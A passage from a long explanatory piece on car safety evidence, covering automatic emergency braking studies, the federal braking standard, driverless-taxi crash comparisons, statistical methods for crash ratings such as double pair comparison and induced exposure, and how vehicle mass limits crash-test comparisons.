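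If AEB's benefit comes from competence, more competent systems should prevent more crashes, and PARTS found that they do. AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 46 percent in 2015–2017 models and by 52 percent in 2021–2023 models. PARTS also compared road results with NHTSA's track tests. In one test, a car traveling at 45 mph must brake by itself behind a car moving at 20 mph. AEB was less effective on the road in models that did not meet the test's requirements. The link is imperfect, though, because models with no test results did better than average.

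AEB's competence varies with the conditions. PARTS found it less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on curves, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck. It was also less effective for older drivers, with a reduction of 52 percent for drivers under 25 but only 35 percent for those 75 or older. A fully automatic system ought to work equally well for drivers of any age, so some of the benefit may come from the warning, which helps only if the driver reacts in time.

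The newest study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), examined 495,253 vehicles that had hit the vehicle in front. Vehicles with AEB made up an unexpectedly large share of those that crashed on ice or snow. PARTS suggests poor traction or limited sensors as possible reasons. If the car in the earlier example could slow at only 3 meters per second squared, as on snow, detection at 40 meters would no longer prevent the crash, and the car would hit at 33 mph. The study shows an association and does not measure effectiveness directly. About 98 percent of the crashes were on dry or wet roads, so winter failures have little effect on the overall figure.

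### Slower impacts

AEB can also reduce injuries by making a crash slower, as in the second and third rows of the stopping-distance table. One would therefore expect it to reduce injury crashes by more than it reduces crashes in general. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found this only up to a point:

| Rear-end crashes, by worst injury | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
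|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB was not designed for. The point about speed is plausible because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while sensor range stays the same.

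The study cannot distinguish injuries that AEB prevented by avoiding the crash from those it prevented by slowing the impact, because either way the crash drops out of the injury count. AEB's measured benefit in studies of injury crashes therefore combines crash avoidance with lower harm per crash, both of which come from the vehicle's competence at sensing and braking.

### Pedestrians and darkness

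Pedestrians are harder to detect and avoid than cars because they are smaller, less predictable and often poorly lit. Estimates of AEB's benefit are therefore less consistent for pedestrians. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes in vehicles whose AEB could detect pedestrians. It found no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

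The study behind this result, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, compared vehicles of the same model with and without the system, which was optional on the models studied. It used both crash rates per insured vehicle and the quasi-induced exposure method. According to a summary by the injury research center at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the odds of a pedestrian crash were 32 percent lower with the system at speed limits of up to 25 mph and 34 percent lower at 30 to 35 mph, but there was no difference at 50 mph or more.

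PARTS's estimates are much lower. In its injury study, pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 8.5 percent, and those causing serious or fatal injury by 10 percent. PARTS covered far more vehicle models, which may partly explain the gap. It also found no clear effect of lighting, but it warns that its sample may have been too small to detect one, so this result gives little reason to doubt the IIHS finding about dark roads.

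Track tests also suggest that darkness is a weakness for automatic emergency braking, though a shrinking one. The motoring organization AAA tested four sedans at 25 mph with a dummy crossing the road. According to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the cars avoided the dummy in 60 percent of night runs, compared with none in a similar test in 2019. Results varied widely between models. When the dummy wore the reflective clothing that road workers wear, some cars did better at night, but in other cases the system failed to detect it. Because AAA tested only four models, the 60 percent figure is weak evidence about cars in general.

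AAA notes that about 77 percent of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night. Pedestrian AEB has performed worst at night, so a high score in a daylight test could easily overstate how many lives it saves.

### The federal braking standard

Almost every new American car now has automatic emergency braking (AEB), but the systems have had to meet only modest requirements. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised IIHS and NHTSA to fit AEB to at least 95 percent of their light vehicles. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A system that slowed a car from 25 to 15 mph before it hit the target would therefore qualify.

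FMVSS No. 127, which the Department of Transportation issued in 2024, requires much more. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a car traveling at 62 mph must detect an obstacle about 62 meters away to stop in time. The system must also activate at up to 90 mph for vehicles. For pedestrians, it must activate at up to 45 mph, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

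No manufacturer has to comply with the standard yet. Large manufacturers have until September 2029, and on November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is asking for evidence on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication, so the 2029 deadline still stands.

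Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. Perez reports that the group found the proposal especially odd because the same department is speeding up the approval of self-driving vehicles, which depend on automatic braking. The technology has improved since 2014, when NHTSA tested four cars and none met all of its draft criteria for braking without the driver. But this improvement doesn't show that manufacturers can meet the new standard by 2029, and NHTSA's case is harder to judge because its test results aren't final.

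### Do drivers use up the extra safety?

All of these systems work alongside a human, who may respond to a more competent car by driving less carefully. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known version of this argument in 1975. He concluded that American drivers had offset almost all the benefits of federal safety standards. In his data, the standards saved some occupants' lives, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

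Peltzman was writing mainly about devices that protect people in a crash. His argument seems more natural for crash avoidance, because a driver can feel better brakes but not a stronger door. Suppose new brakes raise the deceleration of the car in the earlier example from 8 to 9 meters per second squared. The driver could go from 45 to about 47 mph and still stop in 25 meters. If drivers did this, crashes might be as frequent as before but slightly worse on average, because a crash in which nobody braked would involve 12.5 percent more energy.

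A study in Munich in the 1980s compared taxis that had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during hard braking, with otherwise identical taxis that did not. Over three years, the two groups had about the same accident rate. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers noted that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

The study is good evidence that compensation can happen, but taxi drivers are unusual. They earn more by driving faster, and they spend enough time in a car to learn what its brakes can do. Anti-lock brakes also do little to shorten stops on dry roads, so they may not have provided much benefit for compensation to offset.

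ESC and AEB provide a better test of whether compensation is usually complete. The evaluations counted crashes by real drivers, so their results already include any change in behavior. Single-vehicle crashes fell by a third or more with ESC, and rear-end crashes fell by half with AEB, which would not have happened if drivers had fully compensated. Farmer's 7 percent reduction in all crashes and the 13 percent fall in insurance claims also suggest that an increase in other kinds of crashes did not cancel out these gains. Drivers may well compensate somewhat, and the systems might have prevented more crashes if they didn't. ESC and AEB also give drivers few chances to adapt, because most people rarely trigger them.

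### Automated driving

When a car drives itself, no human driver can make up for the system's weaknesses. The software chooses the speed, the following distance and when to brake, so apart from the mistakes of other road users, the crash rate depends almost entirely on the software's competence.

The most detailed comparison comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles its cars had covered through January of that year. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or worse, 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The cars were Jaguar SUVs, a model also sold to the public, so unusual crashworthiness is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

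The human baseline came from police-reported crashes in the same areas. The researchers left out freeways, gave more weight to the places where Waymo drives most, and adjusted for unreported injury crashes. These adjustments matter because a national average would include rural highways, where crashes are less frequent but more deadly.

The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober one. Driverless taxis also travel empty between trips, which lowers the injury count even if the cars drive no more safely. Neither problem seems large enough to explain reductions of this size, although the estimate for serious injuries is based on few crashes.

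The results may not carry over to faster roads. *Driving with Influence* (2026), an engineering paper on crashes involving automated systems, notes that the evidence of safety benefits for fully automated driving comes largely from lower-speed roads. At highway speeds a car needs to detect hazards from much farther away, so a system that is excellent in city traffic could still be mediocre on a highway.

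## Separating crash involvement from injury in real-world data

Deaths per registered vehicle, the measure IIHS used to check its crash tests against road deaths, combine a car's crash rate and the protection it gives with the distance its owners drive:

deaths per vehicle = miles per vehicle × crashes per mile × deaths per crash

In this invented example, three models arrive at the same rate by different routes:

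| | Miles per vehicle per year | Crashes per million miles | Deaths per 1,000 crashes | Deaths per million vehicles per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | 10,000 | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| Sports car | 5,000 | 8 | 1 | 40 |
| Company car | 20,000 | 4 | 0.5 | 40 |

Suppose people in a company car are half as likely to die in a crash as people in other cars, but the company car is driven so much more that its death rate per vehicle doesn't show the difference. Driver behavior also affects the rate. Speeding raises both crashes per mile and deaths per crash, and not wearing a seat belt raises deaths per crash. Even an analyst who knew the miles driven, crashes per mile and deaths per crash would not know how much the car itself contributed.

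Analysts often don't know the factors either. Mileage by model is hard to obtain, and police never hear about many minor crashes. Most of the methods below were designed to work without mileage data, a complete crash count, or both.

### Double pair comparison

The US government's file of fatal crashes covers every crash on a public road since 1975 in which someone died within 30 days. It leaves out crashes that everyone survived, so it cannot show what share of belted drivers survive a crash. To address this, Leonard Evans devised double pair comparison, which compares two kinds of occupant indirectly, by comparing each with a control occupant in the same car.

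Suppose an analyst wants to know how much a seat belt reduces a driver's risk of death, and chooses unbelted front-seat passengers as the control. The counts are invented:

| | Drivers who died | Control passengers who died | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with a belted driver | A = 60 | B = 100 | 0.60 |
| Cars with an unbelted driver | C = 105 | D = 100 | 1.05 |

The risk ratio is

R = (A ÷ B) ÷ (C ÷ D) = 0.60 ÷ 1.05 = 0.57

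so the belt reduces the driver's risk of death by 43 percent.

The passengers are needed as a control because unbelted drivers may have more severe crashes. Suppose the deaths came from 4,000 crashes with belted drivers and 2,000 with unbelted drivers. Then 1.5 percent of belted drivers and 5.25 percent of unbelted drivers died, and comparing these rates directly would suggest that belts reduced deaths by 71 percent. But the passengers, who never wore belts, died twice as often in the crashes with unbelted drivers (5 percent against 2.5). Those crashes were evidently more severe, and dividing driver deaths by passenger deaths in each group corrects for that.

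This works if a more severe crash raises the driver's and the passenger's risk in the same proportion, and if the control passengers in the two groups are equally frail. If unbelted drivers mostly carried young passengers, who survive more easily, D would be too small and the belt would look more effective than it is. Survivors who falsely tell police they wore a belt would bias the result in the same direction.

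The method also needs many deaths. Evans's formula for the standard error is

ΔR = R × √(σ² + 1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D)

where σ is an allowance for other sources of error, set at 0.05 or 0.1. With σ = 0.1, the standard error in the example is 0.14, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, used double pair comparison to test whether women are more likely than men to die in similar crashes. One of their comparisons covered belted drivers aged about 25, with belted male passengers aged 25 to 34 as the control. In cars driven by women, 59 drivers and 53 passengers died, a ratio of 1.11. In cars driven by men, 103 drivers and 110 passengers died, a ratio of 0.94. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives R, the estimated fatality risk of female drivers relative to male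 drivers, which is 1.19.

They repeated this with seven other groups of passengers. The results ranged from 0.38 to 1.95, mostly because some groups had very few deaths, and the weighted average was 1.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.27. They got a clearer result for 2010 to 2020 by pooling drivers and front-seat passengers, belted and unbelted. Women of 25 had a 12 percent higher risk than men of the same age, with an interval of 4 to 21 percent. For 1975 to 2020, which included far more deaths, the figure was 20 percent.

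Men's and women's crash rates and driving distances cancel out of this comparison. Abrams and Bass suspect that vehicle design and unrealistic crash-test dummies explain part of the gap, but they could not test this because the records do not include causes of death.

### Two drivers in the same crash

The Swedish insurer Folksam adapted Evans's idea to rate cars. In a crash between two cars, the other driver can serve as the control. The analyst takes all such crashes involving one model, the case car, and sorts them by who was hurt:

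- x1 is the number of crashes that injured both drivers.
- x2 is the number that injured only the driver of the case car.
- x3 is the number that injured only the other driver.

The case driver's relative risk is then

R = (x1 + x2) ÷ (x1 + x3)

The formula does not use crashes in which neither driver was hurt, so it works even where police record only injury crashes. Comparing two drivers in the same collision also removes much of the effect of speed. The main assumption is that every car model collides with a similar mix of other cars.

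The weakness is in the denominator. The number of injured drivers in the other cars depends partly on what the case car does to them, as in this invented example of 1,000 crashes for each of two models:

| | Both injured (x1) | Only case driver (x2) | Only other driver (x3) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 20 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Model Q | 32 | 68 | 128 | 0.63 |

Each model had 100 injured drivers, so the two protect their drivers equally well. Model Q looks 37 percent safer only because its crashes injured 160 drivers of other vehicles instead of 100. The ratio mixes crashworthiness with aggressivity, the harm a vehicle does to people outside it, and a car scores better for having more of either.

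The assumption about similar opponents is easier to relax. Pastor, in *Paired-Comparison Study*, used German police records from 1998 to 2004 to compare Euro NCAP's frontal results with injuries in frontal collisions between two cars. The study used a Bradley–Terry model. In its standard form, each car has a strength s, and the chance that car i comes off better than car j is s(i) ÷ (s(i) + s(j)). A car with a strength of 3 would come off better than one with a strength of 1 in three out of four crashes. Because the model estimates all the strengths together, a car gets less credit for doing well against weak opponents. But a car can still raise its score by injuring the other driver, so aggressivity remains part of the score.

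A violent collision between two cars endangers both drivers, so analysts can't treat them as unrelated cases. *Multi Level Statistical Models*, a paper on crashworthiness assessment, shows that ignoring this pairing can seriously bias the results. Its models group drivers by crash and can include single-car crashes as well as collisions.

### Induced exposure

PARTS's estimate that automatic emergency braking (AEB) halves rear-end crashes rests on induced exposure, which uses crashes that a system cannot affect as a substitute for mileage. The general formula is

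reduction = 1 − (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)

Here a and b are the numbers of relevant crashes and control crashes among vehicles with the system, and c and d are the corresponding numbers for vehicles without it.

The method assumes that control crashes rise and fall in proportion to driving and that the system does not affect them. Daytime running lights can violate the second assumption because they make a car easier for everyone to see. Suppose a package of lights and automatic braking halves the crashes a driver causes and also prevents a fifth of the control crashes, which other people cause by running into the car. The analyst would calculate a reduction of 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5 percent, instead of 50 percent.

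The first assumption is harder to check. Monash University's used car ratings originally included a crash avoidance score based on crashes per registered vehicle. The score used crashes in which the driver was not at fault as a proxy for distance traveled. In *Vehicle Safety Ratings Estimated from Police-Reported Crash Data*, Newstead, Rampollard and colleagues (2022) give three reasons for abandoning it. They could not tell how well the not-at-fault crashes represented travel. They also had to adjust for vehicle type, as a rough proxy for how people used the vehicle, which made it impossible to compare types. The confidence intervals for individual models were too wide to be useful.

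Induced exposure is therefore more convincing for a crash avoidance system than for a model of car. A system can be studied across millions of vehicles and is designed to prevent a specific kind of crash. A model's tendency to crash depends on who buys it, and careful drivers probably also avoid some of the crashes that other people would have caused.

### The Monash ratings

Monash's crashworthiness ratings take the crash as given, so they do not need mileage. They multiply two probabilities:

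crashworthiness rating = injury risk × injury severity

Injury risk is the chance that a driver is injured when a crash is serious enough for a vehicle to be towed away. Injury severity is the chance that an injured driver dies or is admitted to hospital. The rating is the product of the two, and lower is better. Across the vehicles in the 2022 edition, injury risk was 18.52 percent and injury severity was 22.40 percent, which gives a rating of 4.15 percent. About 4 of every 100 drivers in such crashes therefore died or were admitted to hospital.

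Dividing the calculation into two parts allowed Newstead and colleagues to use more of the data. They estimated injury risk from 3.1 million drivers in four Australian states that recorded crashes without injuries for at least part of the period. Victoria and New Zealand reliably record only injury crashes, but their data could still contribute to the estimate of severity, which used 905,000 injured drivers.

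The raw percentages for each model also reflect who drives it and where. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression to each part:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + effect of the model + effects of the driver and the crash

Here p is the probability of injury, or of serious injury for someone already injured. The driver effects are age and sex, and the crash effects are the speed limit, number of vehicles, state or country, and year. The regression also allows these effects to depend on one another, so age, for example, can matter more on roads with higher speed limits. The analyst can then use the estimated effects to calculate what each vehicle model's injury rate would be if every model had the same mix of drivers and crashes.

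The first three columns of figures below show Newstead and colleagues' results for six of their ten market groups. The last column gives their estimate of crash avoidance, explained later.

| | Injury risk | Injury severity | Crashworthiness rating | Crashes prevented if all the rated systems are fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large SUVs | 14.1% | 21.8% | 3.06% | 16.8% |
| Medium SUVs | 16.9% | 20.1% | 3.38% | 14.7% |
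| Large cars | 18.3% | 22.3% | 4.09% | 12.0% |
| Medium cars | 19.2% | 21.4% | 4.10% | 11.3% |
| Small cars | 21.4% | 22.1% | 4.71% | 10.9% |
| Light cars | 23.8% | 23.3% | 5.55% | 10.6% |

The groups differ mainly in how likely drivers are to be injured at all. When a driver is injured, the injury is about as likely to be serious in a light car as in a large SUV.

Individual models vary far more, with injury risk ranging from 6 percent in the 2014–2020 Porsche Macan to 51 percent in the Daihatsu Hi-Jet, a van from the 1980s. Some estimates are much more precise than others. The 95 percent confidence interval for injury risk was less than 1 percentage point wide for the 1997–2002 Holden Commodore, a very common car in Australia, but 19 points wide for a rare Nissan. The latest edition, *Vehicle Safety Ratings Estimated from Police-Reported Crash Data* (Rampollard, Keall and colleagues, 2025),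 rates the crashworthiness of 867 models, up from 805 in 2022.

The largest gap in the method is that police do not record how violent an impact was. The speed limit is a rough substitute, but a driver doing 60 mph in a 40 mph zone counts the same as one doing 40. If the owners of one model habitually speed, the regression will attribute their injuries to the car.

Some of the ratings suggest this. The NSW Government's *Used Car Safety Ratings 2023* (2023), a buyers' guide based on the Monash estimates, gives stars for protecting other road users as well as the driver. Most small cars get four or five stars for protecting others, but two sporty ones from the 1990s, the Toyota MR2 and the Nissan 200SX, got one star in each category. A small car that is unusually dangerous to both its driver and other road users may well have been going fast when it crashed. However, the Mazda MX-5, also a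 small sports car, got five stars for protecting others, so the pattern isn't consistent. Newstead and colleagues cite an analysis which found that differences between ratings were mainly due to the vehicles, but it dates from 1992.

### Rating crash avoidance by equipment

Having abandoned induced exposure for individual models, Newstead and colleagues now rate crash avoidance by the systems a car has:

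share of crashes not avoided = 1 − (c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …)

For each system, c is the share of crashes that it could affect, and a is the share of those that it prevents, as estimated in earlier evaluations. High-speed AEB, for example, is relevant to about 25.3 percent of medium SUVs' injury crashes and prevents an estimated 22 percent of these. It therefore prevents an estimated 5.6 percent (c × a) of all the group's injury crashes.

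Adding up the percentages of crashes that each system would prevent counts some crashes twice, because two systems may be able to prevent the same crash. In large SUVs, electronic stability control (ESC) alone would prevent 8.3 percent of crashes, and a system that steers a drifting car back into its lane would prevent 1.5 percent. Together they would prevent 9.4 percent, slightly less than the sum of 9.8 percent.

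The table's last column compares vehicles that have the systems with the same vehicles without them, and large SUVs benefit most. ESC accounts for much of this, since it prevents an estimated 82 percent of single-vehicle rollovers in SUVs and 34 percent in cars. The column does not compare crash rates between vehicle types, so a large SUV with every system could still crash more often than a light car with none.

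The score also does not reflect how well a particular manufacturer's system works. Two medium SUVs with the same list of equipment get the same score, even if one has much better sensors or brakes. Monash estimates a model's crashworthiness from that model's own crashes, but its crash avoidance rating is closer to a prediction from a specification sheet.

### Electric cars and pedestrians

Some people worry that electric cars endanger pedestrians because the cars are quiet and heavy. Quietness would mainly cause more collisions, while weight would mainly make the injuries worse. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* (Wadud, 2025) examined collisions and injury severity separately, using British police records of pedestrians hit by cars and taxis.

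The first part of the study counted pedestrian casualties, meaning people with any recorded injury, per billion miles driven from 2019 to 2023. The second part used logistic regression on 53,090 casualties from 2019 to 2022 to estimate the odds that an injury was severe, meaning serious or fatal. It adjusted for factors including the pedestrian's age, the driver's age and sex, the speed limit, the lighting, and the age and type of vehicle.

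| | Casualties per billion miles | Odds of severe injury, given a casualty (combustion = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 57.8 | 0.98 |
| Combustion cars | 58.9 | 1 |
| Hybrids | 120.1 | 0.77 |

Electric and combustion cars had nearly the same casualty rates and injury severity. The ratio of their casualty rates was 0.99 (95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 1.08), and the small difference in severity could easily be due to chance. Hybrids injured twice as many pedestrians per mile, but the injuries were less often severe. A single figure for deaths or serious injuries would have hidden these opposite results.

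The severity result is reasonably direct, but the casualty rate depends on an estimate of how far each type of car was driven. Britain publishes total car mileage, and Wadud divided it among the three types by their share of registered cars. This assumes that the average hybrid travels as far as the average combustion car. Wadud corrected the estimate for electric cars, whose mileage has risen as their batteries improved, using odometer readings from annual inspections. These cover only cars more than three years old. The police records did not always give the type of engine, so Wadud divided the unknown cases in proportion to the known ones.

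The assumption about mileage is probably wrong for hybrids. They are popular with taxi drivers, who drive three to four times as far as private motorists. If taxis cover 3.5 times the usual distance, about 42 percent of hybrids would have to be taxis to explain the whole gap (1 + 0.42 × 2.5 = 2.05). That seems high, so mileage is unlikely to be the only cause. Taxis also work mainly in towns, where there are more pedestrians and traffic is slower. This would help to explain both hybrid results, since the data include speed limits but not the cars' actual speeds.

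Quietness may have mattered more in the past. Since July 2019, new electric and hybrid models in Britain have had to make an artificial sound at low speeds. Between 2014–2018 and 2019–2023, the casualty rate fell from 137 to 58 for electric cars and from 202 to 120 for hybrids, compared with a fall from 74 to 59 for combustion cars. The larger falls are consistent with the sound having helped. But there were so few electric cars in the early years that their rate varied widely even before the rule existed, falling from 329 in 2014 to 143 in 2015.

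Electric cars' extra weight might still make crashes more harmful. These cars are newer on average, so more of them have automatic braking, which can reduce the speed of an impact and offset the extra weight. The records do not show which cars had automatic braking, so Wadud could not rule out that an electric car does more harm than a combustion car with the same equipment.

The study does not completely separate collisions from injuries. Police seldom record collisions in which the pedestrian is unhurt, so the casualty rate also depends on how likely a collision is to cause an injury. A car that often hit pedestrians but seldom injured them would therefore appear to hit few.

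### When light crashes disappear

A system that prevents only light crashes can make a car look less crashworthy, as in the earlier example of parking-lot bumps. The same thing can happen when it prevents some heavy crashes too. Suppose that a group of cars has 1,000 crashes. Of these, 800 are light, with a 1 percent chance of serious injury, and 200 are heavy, with a 10 percent chance. The manufacturer then fits AEB, which prevents half of the light crashes but only a tenth of the heavy ones:

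| | Without AEB | With AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Light crashes | 800 | 400 |
| Serious injuries in light crashes | 8 | 4 |
| Heavy crashes | 200 | 180 |
| Serious injuries in heavy crashes | 20 | 18 |
| All crashes | 1,000 | 580 |
| All serious injuries | 28 | 22 |
| Serious injuries per crash | 2.8% | 3.8% |

Injuries fall by 21 percent, but injuries per crash rise by 35 percent because the remaining crashes are more severe on average. The risk of injury within each type of crash has not changed.

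An analyst who knows how severe each crash was can correct for this by standardizing, or applying the new injury rates to the old mix of crashes. Here that gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, so the false increase disappears. Delta-v would be a suitable measure of severity, but police records like those Monash uses do not contain it.

Adjusting for the speed limit instead removes only part of the error. Suppose 700 of the light crashes and 50 of the heavy ones were on slow roads, and the rest were on fast roads. Without AEB, the injury rates are 1.6 percent on slow roads and 6.4 percent on fast ones. With AEB, they rise to 2.0 and 7.6 percent because there are fewer light crashes on both. Applying these rates to the original mix of roads gives 3.4 percent, so the adjustment removes less than half of the false increase.

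This may be affecting real ratings. According to the NSW Government's 2023 guide, drivers of 2021 models had a 50 percent lower risk of death or serious injury in a crash than drivers of 2001 models. Monash University's 2025 figure for 2023 models was 43 percent. Cars are unlikely to have become less protective in two years. The spread of automatic braking could have removed light crashes from the newer cars' record, but the difference could also be due to chance, since the newest models in any edition have had few crashes.

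Comparing the driver with a control occupant in the same crash is less vulnerable to bias from the light collisions that AEB prevents. Each prevented collision removes both people from the data, so the ratio of their injury risks changes only if it differs between light and heavy crashes. Analysts can also compare cars in crashes that AEB does not affect, such as when another vehicle hits the side of a stationary car.

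Monash's researchers faced a related problem with crashes that a system makes milder but does not prevent. If ESC turns a fatal crash into one that only bruises the driver, the model's crashworthiness rating improves, and counting that life as saved by crash avoidance too would count it twice. ESC prevents a larger share of serious crashes than of crashes in general, so Newstead and colleagues based their crash avoidance estimates on injury crashes of all severities rather than on serious crashes alone. This reduces the overlap, but some probably remains, because a crash also drops out of the injury data when ESC reduces its outcome from a minor injury to vehicle damage.

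### Crashes that police do not record

Injury per crash also depends on which crashes the records include. In two-vehicle crashes in the Monash data, 54 percent of drivers in the other vehicle were injured in Victoria, compared with 22 percent in New South Wales. The gap is mainly because Victoria's records leave out most crashes in which nobody was hurt. Newstead and colleagues therefore did not use them to estimate injury risk.

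Reporting rules can also change over time. In July 2003, South Australia raised the threshold for processing crashes that caused only property damage from $1,000 to $3,000. Injuries per recorded crash would have risen as a result, because light crashes disappeared from the records, as they do with AEB. The state kept processing every crash in which a vehicle needed towing, so counting only those crashes gives a steadier denominator. The regression's terms for state and year should account for most of the remaining differences.

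Injuries can be missing or misclassified too. Researchers who compared injury compensation claims in Victoria with police reports for 1987 to 1998 could match only 57 to 71 percent of each year's claims, although some matches may have failed because of clerical errors. In New South Wales, the authorities stopped counting people treated only in an emergency department as hospital admissions. This change alone reduced the number of serious injuries recorded for 2005 to 2017 by 19 percent.

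Researchers can scale up crash figures when they have a separate estimate of the crashes missing from the records. Reversing cars often hit pedestrians in driveways and other private places, which official crash records do not cover. Newstead and colleagues therefore multiply the estimated benefit of reversing cameras and sensors by four. For medium cars, reversing crashes are 0.5 percent of recorded crashes and the technology prevents 30 percent of them, so the benefit is 0.15 percent of all crashes before the adjustment and 0.6 percent after it.

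No such multiplier exists for individual car models, so the ratings rest on the assumption that police record crashes and injuries equally well for every model. If police missed half of the light crashes of every model, each model's estimated injury risk would be too high, but the ranking of models would stay roughly the same. The ranking could change if, for example, owners of expensive cars reported minor damage more often because of their insurance. Their cars would then have more crashes without injury on record and would look more protective than they are.

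## Vehicle mass and the limits of crash-test comparison

In the Monash data, a crash was much more likely to injure the driver of a light car than the driver of a large SUV. Part of that gap probably comes from weight alone. When two vehicles collide, the lighter one changes velocity more, however well it is designed. A frontal crash test cannot show this because it involves only one vehicle.

### Delta-v in a head-on crash

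Suppose two cars with masses m₁ and m₂ drive straight at each other at speeds v₁ and v₂. On impact they lock together and move off at a common velocity V, which is positive if they go the way car 1 was going. Momentum is the same before and after the crash:

m₁v₁ − m₂v₂ = (m₁ + m₂) × V

Car 1's delta-v is v₁ − V. Solving the equation for V and substituting gives

delta-v of car 1 = (v₁ + v₂) × m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

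Each car's delta-v is the closing speed, v₁ + v₂, times the other car's share of the total mass.

If a 1,200 kg car and a 2,000 kg car collide head-on at 50 km/h each, the closing speed is 100 km/h. The heavy car has 62.5 percent of the combined mass, so the light car's delta-v is 62.5 km/h and the heavy car's is 37.5 km/h. The heavy car continues forward at 12.5 km/h, pushing the light one backward.

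Real cars also bounce apart a little, which increases both delta-vs but doesn't change their ratio. The two cars push on each other with equal force for the same length of time, so this ratio is always the inverse of the ratio of their masses, here 5 to 3.

A car's mass affects its driver's risk of death even in a collision with a much heavier vehicle. In an example from Leonard Evans's *Vehicle mass and size* (2004), a car and a 12,000 kg truck collide head-on, each travelling at 50 km/h. The car's delta-v is 87 km/h if its mass is 1,800 kg and 93 km/h if its mass is 900 kg. Evans estimates that this 7 percent increase in delta-v raises the car driver's risk of death by 27 percent.

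### Each car against its twin

When two identical cars meet head-on at the same speed, both stop where they touch. Evans remarks that an observer could hardly tell this crash from one car hitting an unbreakable mirror. A rigid wall stops a car in the same way, which is why NHTSA likens its frontal test to a crash between two similar vehicles. The IIHS moderate overlap test uses a deformable barrier, but it also resembles a crash with a vehicle of the same weight.

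In a wall test at 50 km/h, the light car and the heavy car would each have a delta-v (change in velocity) of about 50 km/h. If their dummies recorded the same forces, the two cars would earn the same star rating. On the road, a collision between them would be much more violent than the test for the light car and milder than the test for the heavy one. Equal frontal star ratings therefore do not mean equal protection when a light car and a heavy car collide.

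The light car's structure may also perform worse in a collision with the heavy car than in its test. Suppose each car's front crumples by half a meter when the car hits a wall at 50 km/h. To absorb the car's energy over that distance, the light car's front must resist with an average force of about 231 kilonewtons, and the heavy car's with about 386. When the two cars collide, the forces on their fronts are equal, so the light car's weaker front gives way first.

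In a demonstration, IIHS (2018) crashed each of two small cars with good ratings into a larger vehicle from the same manufacturer. All four vehicles were traveling at 40 mph, and the impact covered half of the smaller vehicle's width. The Kia Forte weighed 928 pounds less than the Kia Sorento SUV it hit, and the Toyota Yaris iA weighed 1,033 pounds less than the Toyota Avalon. Based on the dummies' readings, the drivers of both small cars would probably have had head injuries. In the larger vehicles, the only likely problem was a possible right-leg injury.

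The Forte's footwell caved in by up to 8 inches and the Yaris iA's by up to 10, and IIHS rated both structures "acceptable" instead of "good". The larger vehicles were two or three years older than the small ones, so newer design does not explain their advantage. But they were both bigger and heavier, and two crashes are not enough to determine how much each difference contributed.

### Which ratings buyers can compare

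The 250-pound limit on comparing frontal ratings exists because crashing into a wall tests each vehicle against its own weight. NHTSA also requires the two vehicles to belong to the same class, so a buyer may compare a 3,400-pound passenger car with a 3,650-pound one, but not a 3,600-pound pickup with a 3,400-pound van. The same limits apply to NHTSA's overall score, which includes the frontal result.

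IIHS's *About our tests* says that frontal crash test results can't be compared across weight classes, and that when two vehicles have equivalent frontal ratings, the heavier one usually protects its occupants better in real crashes. It doesn't specify how many pounds apart two vehicles can be for their results to be comparable.

| Test | What happens | Valid comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA frontal | Vehicle hits a fixed wall at 35 mph | Same class, within 250 pounds |
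| IIHS frontal | Vehicle hits a fixed barrier at 40 mph | Same weight class |
| NHTSA side barrier | 3,015-pound barrier hits the vehicle at 38.5 mph | All vehicles |
| IIHS side | 4,200-pound barrier hits the vehicle at 37 mph | All vehicles |
| NHTSA side pole | Vehicle slides into a pole at 20 mph | All vehicles |
| NHTSA rollover | Calculation from the vehicle's shape, plus a steering maneuver | All vehicles |

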